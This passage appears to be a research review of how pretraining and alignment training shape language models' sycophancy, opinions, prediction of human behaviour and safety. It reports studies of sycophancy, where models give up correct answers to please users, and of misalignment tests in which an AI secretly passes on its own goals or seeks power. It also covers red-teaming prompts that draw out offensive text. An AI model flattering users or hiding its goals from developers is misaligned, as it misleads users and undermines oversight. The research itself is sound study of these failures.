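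Qwen is a clear exception, because its base model changed more often than its aligned version. Gupta and colleagues note that Qwen's developers used earlier aligned models to filter the pretraining data and write some of it. This may have made the base model behave more like an assistant, but the comparison cannot test that explanation.

#### Which stage of training is responsible

People often blame preference training, because raters may prefer responses that agree with them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that flattery increases if flattering responses are overrepresented among the base model's high-reward responses. The reweighting formula of Korbak and colleagues shows why. Summing it over all flattering responses and over all others gives

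new odds = old odds × E[exp(r/b) | flattering] / E[exp(r/b) | other]

Here r is the reward, b is the weight of the penalty, and each E is an average over the base model's responses of that kind. If 20% of the base model's responses are flattering and the first average is twice the second, training doubles the odds of flattery from 1:4 to 2:4, which raises its probability from 20% to 33%. If the raters disliked flattery, the ratio of the two averages would fall below 1 and the same training would make flattery less likely.

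Preference training can increase flattery, but much of the increase seems to come before that stage. Gupta and colleagues found that OLMo 2's rate of changed answers rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning alone.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to track flattery in three families of open models through training. In SycEval, a user disputes a correct answer with increasingly elaborate arguments, and the score is how often the model abandons that answer. The Perez test measures how often a model sides with the user's stated opinion, so a neutral model would score 50%. ELEPHANT measures how far a model's advice protects the user's self-image, for instance by validating bad behaviour. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the three families, and higher scores mean more flattery.

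| Test | Base (%) | After supervised fine-tuning (%) | After preference training (%) | Final model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | 59–78 | 51–61 | 45–64 | 43–68 |
| Perez | 71–72 | 80–92 | 82–92 | 92–94 |
| ELEPHANT | 41–53 | 75–84 | 74–88 | 74–87 |

Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. On ELEPHANT, most of the increase had already appeared after supervised fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues point out, however, that aligned models wrote much of the fine-tuning data. The preferences used to train those earlier models may have entered the new ones through the data they wrote.

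SycEval shows the opposite trend, as every base model scored higher than its final version. The base models abandoned more than half of their correct answers on this test, whereas four of the five base models that Gupta and colleagues tested hardly changed theirs.

#### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues argue that studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A model changes its answer only if a suggestion outweighs the answer's lead, which here means

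lead = log P(own answer) − log P(suggested answer)

A model can look resistant to flattery merely because it is very confident in its original answer. Suppose a base model's answer has a lead of 1 and a user's claim reduces that lead by 1.5, so the model changes its answer. If an aligned model's answer has a lead of 5 and the same claim reduces it by 3, the aligned model keeps its answer, although the claim affected it twice as much.

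When Yao and colleagues put a claim before the question, it influenced every base model. A professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger described as usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons, the claim that had more influence on a base model also had more influence on its released version. Some of this influence isn't deference, because a sentence that merely mentioned an option had at least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

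Base models behaved differently in conversation. After a model answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that the researchers could measure usually kept their answers. The released models, which had alignment training, gave up more than half of the answers they were least sure of and between 6% and 52% of those they were surest of. If the user named another option, they switched to it 61% to 100% of the time, compared with 12% to 52% when the same sentence came before the question.

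This distinction does not resolve every conflict. When a claim came before the question, Yao and colleagues found that aligned models changed their answers less often than base models, while Gupta and colleagues found the reverse in four out of five families. Chat templates are not an obvious explanation, because Yao and colleagues tested both layouts and the template neither created nor removed the behaviour. SycEval also tests conversation, yet its base models gave in readily. Its users offer reasons and citations instead of a bare objection, which may explain part of the difference.

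The main flaw in all these comparisons is that they score only the base model outputs that already look like answers, which leaves many outputs out. Yang and colleagues discarded responses in which a model made up its own questions, which base models did especially often. Yao and colleagues had to leave the OLMo 2 base model out of the conversation test because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn.

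## Whose values base models express

In tests of truthfulness and refusal, some responses count as better than others no matter who is asking. People disagree about immigration, religion and how to divide money, so anyone testing a model's values on those subjects has to specify whose values count, and whether "values" means what people think and do or what they believe they ought to do.

### What people do and what they endorse

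*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the goals of alignment training, distinguishes three levels. A model meets the first, human instructions, if it completes the tasks people give it. It meets the second, human preferences, if it also completes them in a way people like, which developers usually teach through examples and comparisons without stating a rule. The third and most demanding is human values, which the survey defines as a measure of what is good and bad, and of what ought to be done, for humanity as a whole. Developers usually write these values down as principles, such as being helpful, honest and harmless.

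This definition is normative: it concerns the standards people endorse. But the same survey lists questionnaires such as the World Values Survey among the ways to test a model's values, and these are descriptive because they record what people think, whether or not anyone would recommend it. The two kinds of test can give opposite results. For example, most people would agree that negotiators should be honest, yet many people bluff. A model that predicts bluffing describes people accurately, but an assistant that bluffs its own user violates a norm that most people share.

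Pretraining rewards a model for describing people accurately, at least those who write on the web. To predict a forum argument, the model has to give some probability to spiteful and prejudiced replies as well as patient ones. A base model could therefore predict people's behavior well and still be a bad assistant.

### Reading opinions from answer probabilities

The usual way to measure a model's opinions comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The prompt contains a survey question with lettered answers and ends where the chosen letter should come. Researchers take the model's probability for each letter, ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to one. They can then compare this distribution over answers with the answers of real people.

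The base model doesn't have to write an answer, so rambling can't spoil the result. But rescaling the probabilities of the answer letters to total 100% hides a format failure. A model that gives all the letters together only 1% of its probability still appears to have a complete set of opinions.

Santurkar and colleagues score the match on each question as

score = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of answers. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the number of steps it moves along the scale. The distance accounts for the order of the answers, so "a fair amount" is closer to "a great deal" than "not at all" is. The final score is an average over all questions.

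Here is an invented example, with a population and three models:

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | |
| Model with a similar spread | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 0.93 |
| Model with equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.83 |
| Model with a single answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.67 |

The first model has to move 10% of its probability two steps to match the population, so W is 0.2 and the score is 1 − 0.2/3, or about 0.93. The model that always picks the population's favourite answer gets the lowest score, because 60% of people chose something else. The model that gives every answer equal probability scores well even though it contains no information about the population.

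### Opinions before and after alignment training

Santurkar and colleagues applied this method to 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center polls. They compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete, with the American public and 60 groups within it. The table shows the scores of an OpenAI base model, davinci, and a later aligned model, text-davinci-003, for some of the groups.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 |
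|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The base model matched moderates and people with low incomes best, while the aligned model matched liberals and people with high incomes best. The aligned model matched every group in the table less well than the base model did, with the smallest drop for liberals, so alignment training did not move the model towards them.

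The main reason seems to be that text-davinci-003 usually gave more than 99% of its probability to a single answer. For instance, its answers showed over 99% approval of Joe Biden, which is higher than any large group of people would show. Like the single-answer model in the example, it scored badly even with groups whose most common answer it chose. When Santurkar and colleagues compared its answers with each group's most common answers instead of the group's full distribution of answers, they were close to those of liberals and moderates. The researchers describe the result as almost a caricature of those groups.

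The groups that OpenAI's aligned models matched best resemble the young, college-educated contractors who rated responses for InstructGPT. OpenAI has not disclosed the data or raters behind its commercial models, so Santurkar and colleagues note the resemblance without claiming that the contractors' opinions caused it. The companies also described their models incompletely, so the models in the two columns may differ in more than alignment training.

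*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for a matched pair of models. The answers of the base model Llama-2-7B were at a distance of 0.173 from those of survey respondents, compared with 0.308 for Llama-2-7B Chat, which again put most of its probability on one letter. Fine-tuning both models on survey results reduced the distances to 0.106 and 0.109. So although alignment training had greatly changed the model's default answers, it had barely reduced how well the model could learn to predict public opinion.

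### When equal shares look like an opinion

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, 2023) argue that such scores reveal much less about base models than they appear to. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every year. All the models favoured certain letters, particularly "A", regardless of the answers attached to them.

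Suppose a model gives 70% probability to whichever answer is labeled A. It will appear to represent a population that is 70% male if "male" is listed first, and 70% female if "female" is. Averaging over both orders gives 50% for each. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over the possible orders, the base models gave each answer a nearly equal share on every question, even when people's answers were very lopsided, as with whether the respondent had given birth in the past year.

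Equal shares also distort comparisons between groups, because a model with no opinions will best match whichever group is most evenly divided. In the Pew polls that Santurkar and colleagues used, people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants and Catholics gave the most evenly spread answers in their categories. Base models matched those same groups best. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore think the match reflects how divided the groups are, not whose writing was in the training data. Santurkar and colleagues found that their results held when they changed the order of the answers, but that can't rule out this explanation, because the pattern appears with or without a fixed order.

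The criticism applies to aligned models too. Their answers varied more from question to question, but even GPT-4's answers were closer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

A base model whose answers are split almost equally among the options may still have learned something about people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that small models may be unable to handle lettered questions, in which case the test measures a problem with format. A model could have learned thousands of arguments about gun control and still fail to connect the letter C with the position it labels.

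A later benchmark corrects for the credit that equal shares receive. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 collections of human answers, from moral dilemmas to economic choices, and tested 45 models on how well they predicted them. For a single question, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − D(P, Q) / D(P, U))

P is the distribution of people's answers, Q is the model's, and U gives every answer an equal share. D is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Hu and colleagues replace the denominator with its average over a collection of questions. The three models in the invented example would score 50, 0 and −200 under the single-question formula.

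The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. Base models therefore contain some information about what people choose, but this method recovers little of it. The best aligned model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Large aligned models also scored higher than their own base versions. For example, the base version of Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 and the aligned version scored 27.6.

However, Hu and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. They read the base models' answers from letter probabilities but asked the aligned models to state percentages, because aligned models did much better that way. An aligned model can report that 55% of people hold a view even if it would give the same answer almost every time it was asked the question directly. Its higher score shows that it can describe disagreement among people, which its own answers seldom reflect in the studies of letter probabilities.

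### When a model acquires its stances

Answers to lettered questions also don't show whether a model would express the same opinion in ordinary writing. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead measured written responses repeatedly during training. They took 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, from prompts by people in 75 countries. At each checkpoint, they sampled five responses per question and had GPT-4o judge whether each one supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. They averaged these judgements to get the model's stance on the topic. In a sample of 100 responses, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's judgements 92% of the time.

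The researchers fine-tuned four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, each on one of two popular datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains instructions and answers generated by a language model. Developers use both mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to teach them political views.

The two datasets nonetheless gave the same base model different stances. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's responses by 38 percentage points, and the share came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Training on Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15. The datasets leaned the same way, with 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca supportive.

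The size of the first shift is a little uncertain because none of the three categories fits a response that isn't an answer. Bhatia and colleagues added the word "Response:" to the base models' prompts to make answers more likely, but some outputs probably still didn't answer the question. If GPT-4o labeled those outputs neutral, the base models would have looked more neutral than their actual answers were.

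Bhatia and colleagues next applied preference training, using two standard datasets and three methods: direct preference optimization (DPO), proximal policy optimization (PPO, a form of reinforcement learning), and SimPO (a simpler relative of DPO). They conclude that this stage caused little or no change in stance. This fairly summarizes their results on abortion, where the supportive share rose by 5 to 11 points on one of the datasets. It is less accurate for climate change, where the supportive share rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, but only 1 with DPO.

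The preference data may explain the small changes. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took similar stances and differed in length, tone or style. Under Korbak and colleagues' formula, responses with the same reward keep their original probability ratio, so training on such pairs does little to shift a model towards one side of an argument.

Bhatia and colleagues made 9,453 pairs of responses in which one supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive responses as preferred, DPO raised Llama 3 3B's support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO raised it by 15. PPO left it unchanged, probably because it penalizes moving away from the supervised model. Reducing that penalty allowed larger shifts. Preference training can therefore change a model's stances, but the standard datasets contain few pairs that would do so.

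### Predicting what people do

Surveys record what people say about themselves. Two studies from 2026 tested base and aligned models on what people did in games and experiments.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* uses its 120 matched pairs to predict 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks with each round. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides whether to trust a seller who knows the quality of the goods. The other games are price negotiations and repeated matrix games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray.

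Each model received the rules and the game so far, and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to each possible decision. They then correlated these probabilities with what people did. In each pair, the model with the higher correlation won. They excluded pairs in which either model gave too little probability to the allowed decisions or neither predicted people well.

| Setting | Base model won | Aligned model won |
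|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in the games with several rounds. They still won about five times as often when both models received plain text or both received the chat template, so the prompt format does not explain the result. They also won 105 of 108 comparisons when the models were prompted to predict what a human would do. The 235 comparisons are not independent, because the pairs come from only 23 model families, but base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families.

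Aligned models did better than base models when there was no history to take into account, as in matrix games played once, lotteries, and the first round of bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. From the second round on, base models were far ahead, by 82 to 4 in bargaining. This reversal makes it unlikely that alignment training simply damaged the models.

The proposed explanation is that alignment training favours conduct that people approve of, while people in long games bluff, retaliate and bear grudges. Part of the evidence comes from the games played once, where aligned models' predictions were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models. People's choices also followed the equilibrium fairly well, with a correlation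 of 0.62.

But "normative" can mean either what a rational player would do to get the most for themselves or what others would approve of. The equilibrium is normative in the first sense, but not always in the second. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played once, for example, the equilibrium is betrayal. Aligned models are closer to the equilibrium, which is evidence that they give more textbook answers, but not that they predict people will be kinder.

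*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of behaviour. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains about 26 million responses by 208,021 people in psychology experiments. In one experiment, people press a key to say whether strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words. Each transcript covers one person's whole session. The researchers set aside some people's data for testing and scored models on it by the average of −log *p* over each person's responses, as in pretraining.

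Base models predicted people better than instruction-trained and reasoning models did in almost every direct comparison within the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Binz and colleagues report the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It averaged 0.11 for instruction-trained models and 0.14 for reasoning models. Both are small effects, since researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small.

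Among instruction-tuned Qwen models, the difference has grown with each generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period, so worse pretraining does not explain the increase. If the losses followed a normal distribution, a *d* of 0.16 would mean that a randomly chosen loss from the aligned model exceeded one from the base model about 55% of the time. The trend comes from a single developer's models, and other developers may have changed their training in different ways.

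Alignment training must have changed which choices the models considered most likely, because Binz and colleagues found that aligned models had lower accuracy as well as higher losses. Excess certainty could explain the higher losses but not the lower accuracy. Suppose people choose the left option 70% of the time. A model that gives it 70% has an average loss of 0.61, and one that gives it 95% has a loss of 0.93, but both favour the left option and so would guess 70% of the choices correctly.

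The two studies seem to disagree about simple choices. Aligned models did better on lotteries in one, while base models did better in every type of experiment in the other, including risky choices. The difference may arise because Psych-201 usually gives a model many of a person's earlier responses before it predicts the next one, much as a long game gives it the earlier rounds. Base models may be better at continuing a record of one person's behaviour, whatever that behaviour is. If so, part of their advantage has little to do with values.

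Describing the person in the prompt did not help in the same way. Binz and colleagues added details such as age, nationality and education, and the effect on predictions was between −0.02 and 0.02. But further training can make a model more human-like. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of experiments, predicted people better than its starting model even on new tasks, with an average effect of 0.28. Whether training after pretraining makes a model less human-like therefore depends on what developers train it to do.

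### Whether alignment training supplies values or narrows them

These results support two accounts of what alignment training does. It may give values to a model that has none, or it may narrow a wide range of human attitudes to those of particular developers and raters.

The idea that training supplies values fits how base models behave. A base model has no settled position on immigration, for example, because its response depends on the kind of document it appears to be continuing. An assistant needs to be more consistent and to leave out some human attitudes. Almost nobody who wants a model to have human values wants it to be cruel as often as people are online, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that matching a group's opinions perfectly could mean reproducing racist views.

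The values an assistant expresses come at least partly from its base model. Base models predicted retaliation and bargaining before any assistant training, and Llama 3 3B changed its stance on immigration within the first tenth of fine-tuning. Such a quick change is easier to explain if the model could already write a neutral answer and training made it the usual one. A short prompt could also get Llama-2-70B to refuse requests before alignment training.

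The idea that training narrows a base model's spread of attitudes explains text-davinci-003's near-total certainty and aligned models' poor predictions in long games. However, that spread is not a fair sample of humanity. A base model's survey answers can be split almost equally among the options, and even the earliest models matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly. The attitudes that training favors also don't come only from raters. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies in WildChat and another model generated Alpaca, so fine-tuning on these datasets passes on some attitudes from earlier models, whose developers and raters may have had different aims.

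Which account fits better may depend on how much people agree. Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people gave the same answer and made them worse where people were divided. Tuning would have this effect if it made the model more certain of its answers. Suppose a base model gives an answer a probability of 75% and training raises that to 99%. The model's error then falls from 20 percentage points to 4 if 95% of people choose that answer, but rises from 20 to 44 if only 55% do.

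Few people would object if a model became more certain that torturing a friend is wrong, but if it became as certain about immigration, it would express only one side of a real disagreement. The finding by Hu and colleagues is only indirect evidence about such moral questions, because their benchmark also includes factual questions, on which a model can match the majority just by knowing the answer.

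## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Comparing a base model with its aligned version shows what alignment training changed, but not why the base model behaved as it did. For example, a base model's toxicity score cannot confirm the common explanation that harmful web text causes toxic output. Researchers can test this explanation by training several models with the same design and amount of training that differ only in their training text or only in their loss. If the models then behave differently, the difference in text or loss is the most likely cause.

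Researchers can't isolate the effect of one change to the pretraining data by comparing released models such as Llama and Qwen, because those models differ in many other ways. They can train models that differ only in that change, but pretraining is expensive, so the models in these experiments are small, and researchers may be able to train each version only once. If so, they can't tell how much two runs of the same version would differ by chance.

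### Labelling bad text instead of removing it

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models of 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens each. The three goals were to avoid offensive text, to avoid revealing personal information, and to write Python code that follows the language's style guide. Despite the paper's title, programs rather than people scored every sentence or line of code in the training text, using a toxicity classifier, a detector of names and addresses, and a style checker.

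The researchers compared standard pretraining with five methods that use these scores.

| Method | Treatment of text with a low score |
|---|---|
| Standard pretraining | The model learns to predict it like any other text |
| Filtering | The researchers discard documents with a low average score and repeat the rest |
| Conditional training | The text stays, with a label that marks it as bad |
| Unlikelihood training | The model learns to make its tokens less likely |
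| Reward-weighted regression | The text counts for less in the loss |
| Advantage-weighted regression | The text counts for less if it scores worse than predicted |

Conditional training worked best overall. The software puts a "good" or "bad" label before each sentence or line, and the model learns to predict the labels along with the text. To generate text, the researchers start with the "good" label. If x is the text so far and y is the next sentence, Bayes' rule gives the probability of y after that label:

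P(y | x, good) = P(y | x) × P(good | x, y) / P(good | x)

Suppose that 10% of the sentences that could come next are offensive, and that the classifier labels 95% of offensive sentences "bad" and 95% of harmless ones "good". After a "good" label, the offensive share falls to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.855), or about 0.6%, which is the offensive text that the classifier missed.

Preference training reweights a model's probabilities in much the same way, but uses a reward instead of the label. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), the thesis that includes this study, presents both methods as ways of conditioning a model on evidence about what people prefer.

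Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 texts from each model without a prompt and scored their toxicity from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.0141 after standard pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training, about 13 times lower. However, the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the outputs, so neither average reflects the kinds of offensive text that the classifier overlooks.

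Filtering also reduced undesirable text, ranking first or second on all three goals. But for two of the goals, it moved the model's predictions furthest from those of a much stronger OpenAI model, which the researchers took as a sign of lost capability. Conditional training did slightly better than standard pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage, and about as well on language tests after fine-tuning. It did worse than standard pretraining at programming. Only filtering matched standard pretraining there, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

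Reward-weighted regression multiplies each segment's log-probability by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score and β is a constant. With unlimited data, the best model under this loss would have the same reweighted probabilities as the best model under preference training. In the experiment, however, the method reduced undesirable text only slightly and reduced capability considerably.

The researchers also tested introducing feedback only late in training. They took standard models that had seen 50% or 90% of the text and trained them with feedback on the rest. For personal information, the final score was 0.0013 with conditional training throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback in about the last tenth. Even a tenth of the text is far more than developers usually use for fine-tuning.

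Early feedback looks better in these figures, but the models that got it early also got more of it, so the comparison can't separate the effects of timing and quantity. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment depends closely on how much feedback a model receives.

Conditionally trained models remained vulnerable to a determined attacker. In ten rounds of automated red-teaming, an aligned OpenAI model wrote prompts to elicit bad text, building on those that had worked before. The conditionally trained models produced up to ten times less offensive text and personal information than the standard ones, but their scores for both kept rising from round to round with no sign of levelling off.

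None of the three goals involved answering a request. A model that starts from the "good" label still continues a document, though in more polite language, so the study is evidence about harmful content, not format.

### Rewriting harmful text and adding refusals

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) made larger changes to the pretraining text of models with 1.7 billion parameters. Two classifiers rated web pages for harm from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept the higher rating. A language model rewrote pages rated 1 to 3 in an educational tone. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.

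The researchers turned pages rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines and explains why. They then turned these dialogues into articles with a moral lesson. They also inserted a warning token at a random 5% of positions in unsafe text. During generation, software can look one token ahead and drop the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the warning token.

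Maini and colleagues tested the models before alignment training by rewriting harmful requests as unfinished text for a model to complete. This avoids a flaw in ordinary refusal tests, where a base model can seem safe because it rambles instead of answering. The standard base model produced harmful completions 44% of the time, compared with 11% for the model trained on the changed pretraining text.

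After alignment training that included refusals, both kinds of model complied with almost no harmful requests. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models again on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the standard model complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. They used this last test to compare the parts of their method.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
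|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages rated 0 for harm | 43.8% |
| With rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| With rewritten pages and refusals | 25.1% |
| With rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| With all of these and warning tokens | about 8% |

Removing every page with any sign of harm made the result slightly worse. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model does not learn how to respond to unsafe text if it has never seen any. The loss of variety could also be responsible, since they acknowledge that training only on safe pages risks losing factual coverage.

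Filtering helped in the study by Korbak and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. A model that has seen little offensive text will rarely write any unprompted, but it may still do so when asked, because its training text contained no examples of anyone declining.

The refusals and moral lessons lowered the rate from 33.6% to 20.0%, more than the rewritten pages did. These additions are effectively alignment data, since the dialogues show an assistant refusing a user. The experiment is good evidence that a base model's default response depends on its pretraining text, but some of the improvement comes from doing alignment training earlier.

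The warning-token results show the benefit of adding the tokens during pretraining more directly. After the mathematics training, the model complied with about 30% of harmful requests when the researchers had introduced the tokens only in fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when the tokens were in the pretraining text. But as in the earlier study, the model that had the tokens in pretraining was also trained on many more of them.

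It is unclear whether the models became less helpful. Maini and colleagues tested them on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects and found no increase in refusals, although they mention in their introduction a modest loss of helpfulness from refusing too often.

Safety interventions sometimes work better when they start later in pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared starting at the beginning of pretraining, 20% of the way through, and 60% of the way through, with the data sources and methods kept fixed. With ordinary sampling, the later starts often gave the most robust models, especially after harmless fine-tuning. An early start worked better when the software steered generation away from unsafe text. Starting early also made safe and harmful examples easier to tell apart in the models' internal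 states.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

A base model can learn from its pretraining text how people act and how AI systems are supposed to act. Novels, films and research papers describe many machines that deceive people or seize power. If a prompt identifies the model as an AI, these descriptions might make it more likely to continue the text with bad behavior. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this idea self-fulfilling misalignment and tested it in *Alignment Pretraining* with models of 6.9 billion parameters.

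Each model learned from about 500 billion tokens of web text and then about 50 billion tokens of selected data. There were four versions:

- an unfiltered model, with ordinary web text
- a filtered model, without most text about AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the web data
- a model with ordinary text plus invented documents about AI systems behaving badly, which made up about 1% of the total
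- a model with ordinary text plus a similar amount of invented documents about AI systems behaving well

Tice and colleagues measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can pass on the goals its developers chose or secretly pass on its own. The score is how often a model picks the bad action, averaged over eight versions of the prompt, half of which list the actions in reverse order.

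The questions came from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The researchers wrote thousands of documents about the situation in each article question but none based on the textbook questions, so the textbook scores are the better test of whether the effect extends to new situations.

All four models then went through the same alignment training. The table shows how often they chose the bad action when the prompt said that the model was an AI.

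| Pretraining text | Base: articles | Base: textbooks | Aligned: articles | Aligned: textbooks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 41.0% | 38.8% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 31.4% | 25.7% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 19.1% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 12.4% | 9.6% |

The documents about good conduct had by far the largest effect, and most of that effect remained after alignment training. They also worked better than removing text about AI. A prompt that described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless further lowered the aligned models' scores on the article questions, to 33.5% for the unfiltered model and 9.3% for the model trained on the documents about good conduct.

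A model that guessed would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so the unfiltered model's 44.7% does not show that it had learned to prefer bad conduct. Favoring one answer position can also raise the score. A model that picked the first answer on 80% of the questions and the good action on the rest would score 40%, if the bad action came first half the time. The unfiltered model had the strongest position preference, so part of its difference from the filtered model may reflect how well each handled the question format.

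It was also less closely matched to the other three than the table suggests, because Tice and colleagues built it from a checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model) from an earlier project. They also could not afford to repeat any run with a different random starting point.

A further experiment avoids most of these problems. The researchers started with the unfiltered model after its 500 billion tokens of web text and added invented documents only to the final 50 billion tokens. The base model trained on documents about good conduct chose the bad action on 6.0% of the article questions and 4.3% of the textbook questions. The one trained on documents about bad conduct chose it on 67.2% of the article questions, well above chance, and 59.8% of the textbook questions. The two models differed in less than a thousandth of their training text, so this is strong evidence that the documents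 caused the difference in scores.

Alignment training narrowed the difference on the article questions from 61 percentage points to 27. It might have narrowed it further if its safety examples had matched the questions, which were about deception and power-seeking by AI systems. The examples dealt mainly with toxic text and dangerous requests from users.

The aligned model behaved better than the unfiltered one when the documents about bad conduct appeared throughout pretraining, but worse when they appeared only near the end. This result has no good explanation. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad conduct easier to correct in later training, but their experiments don't test this.

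The documents about good conduct did not noticeably change how well the models followed format constraints. After alignment training, the unfiltered model and the one trained with these documents both scored 0.62 on IFEval. The average over seven capability tests fell from 0.49 to 0.45, mostly because of lower scores on science questions and everyday physical reasoning. Adding the documents only in the last stage reduced this drop to about two points.

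Tice and colleagues found that their pretraining documents did not reduce emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow harmful training. The improvement from those documents did survive further training on harmless data. The later training in *Safety Pretraining* was also harmless, consisting of school mathematics. The two studies suggest that changing the pretraining text can guard against accidental damage from later training, but neither shows that it can stop someone who deliberately trains a model to do harm.

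Stories about virtuous AI characters helped much less than documents about the kinds of situation in the test. Tice and colleagues suggest that stories contain less information about conduct per token because many of their words describe plot and scenery. But the more effective documents also resembled the test questions more closely, so the large improvement may not extend to very different situations.

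### Assistant text in recent base models

Developers now make similar changes to the pretraining text of ordinary models, usually to improve their abilities. Many add a stage called mid-training between general pretraining and alignment training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model still learns to predict the next token in this stage, but from more carefully selected text. This text often includes question-answer pairs, and instructions with responses that look much like supervised fine-tuning data.

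Tu and colleagues cite evidence that if only about 1% of the mid-training examples are instructions, the model needs much less supervised fine-tuning afterwards. By the usual definition it is still a base model when mid-training ends, because alignment training has not begun, but it has already been trained on some examples of following instructions.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, the researchers included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the last stage of training so that even the base models would know the format of the test.

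Assistant text can also enter the pretraining data by accident, because people publish chatbot output on the web. Suppose again that a reply follows a bare question in 25% of the matching documents. If chatbot transcripts, where a reply always follows the question, grow to make up a fifth of those documents, the rate rises to 0.8 × 25% + 20% = 40%.

Researchers can avoid most chatbot text in the pretraining data by using a model from before such text was common, such as davinci-002. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* gave davinci-002 and other models the first 500 words of human-written texts and compared the style of their continuations with that of the originals. Most models referred to people, places and times more explicitly than the human writers did. Davinci-002 was much closer to the human writers on this measure, which the study attributes to its lack of alignment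 training and of training data from earlier language models.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B matched human style best overall, although the researchers could not rule out chatbot output in its training data. This result does not show that the data was clean. A 500-word passage makes it obvious what kind of document the model is continuing, so a few chatbot transcripts in the training data would hardly affect the result. They would matter much more after a bare question, which gives few clues about the document. Llama is also a newer model, and its greater ability may have outweighed any contamination.

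Some other models were also trained on text without ChatGPT's output. Korbak and colleagues trained theirs from scratch on a text collection from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, but these models are tiny by current standards. The yearly models for financial research exclude later text by design, so at least the versions from before ChatGPT's release are free of its output.

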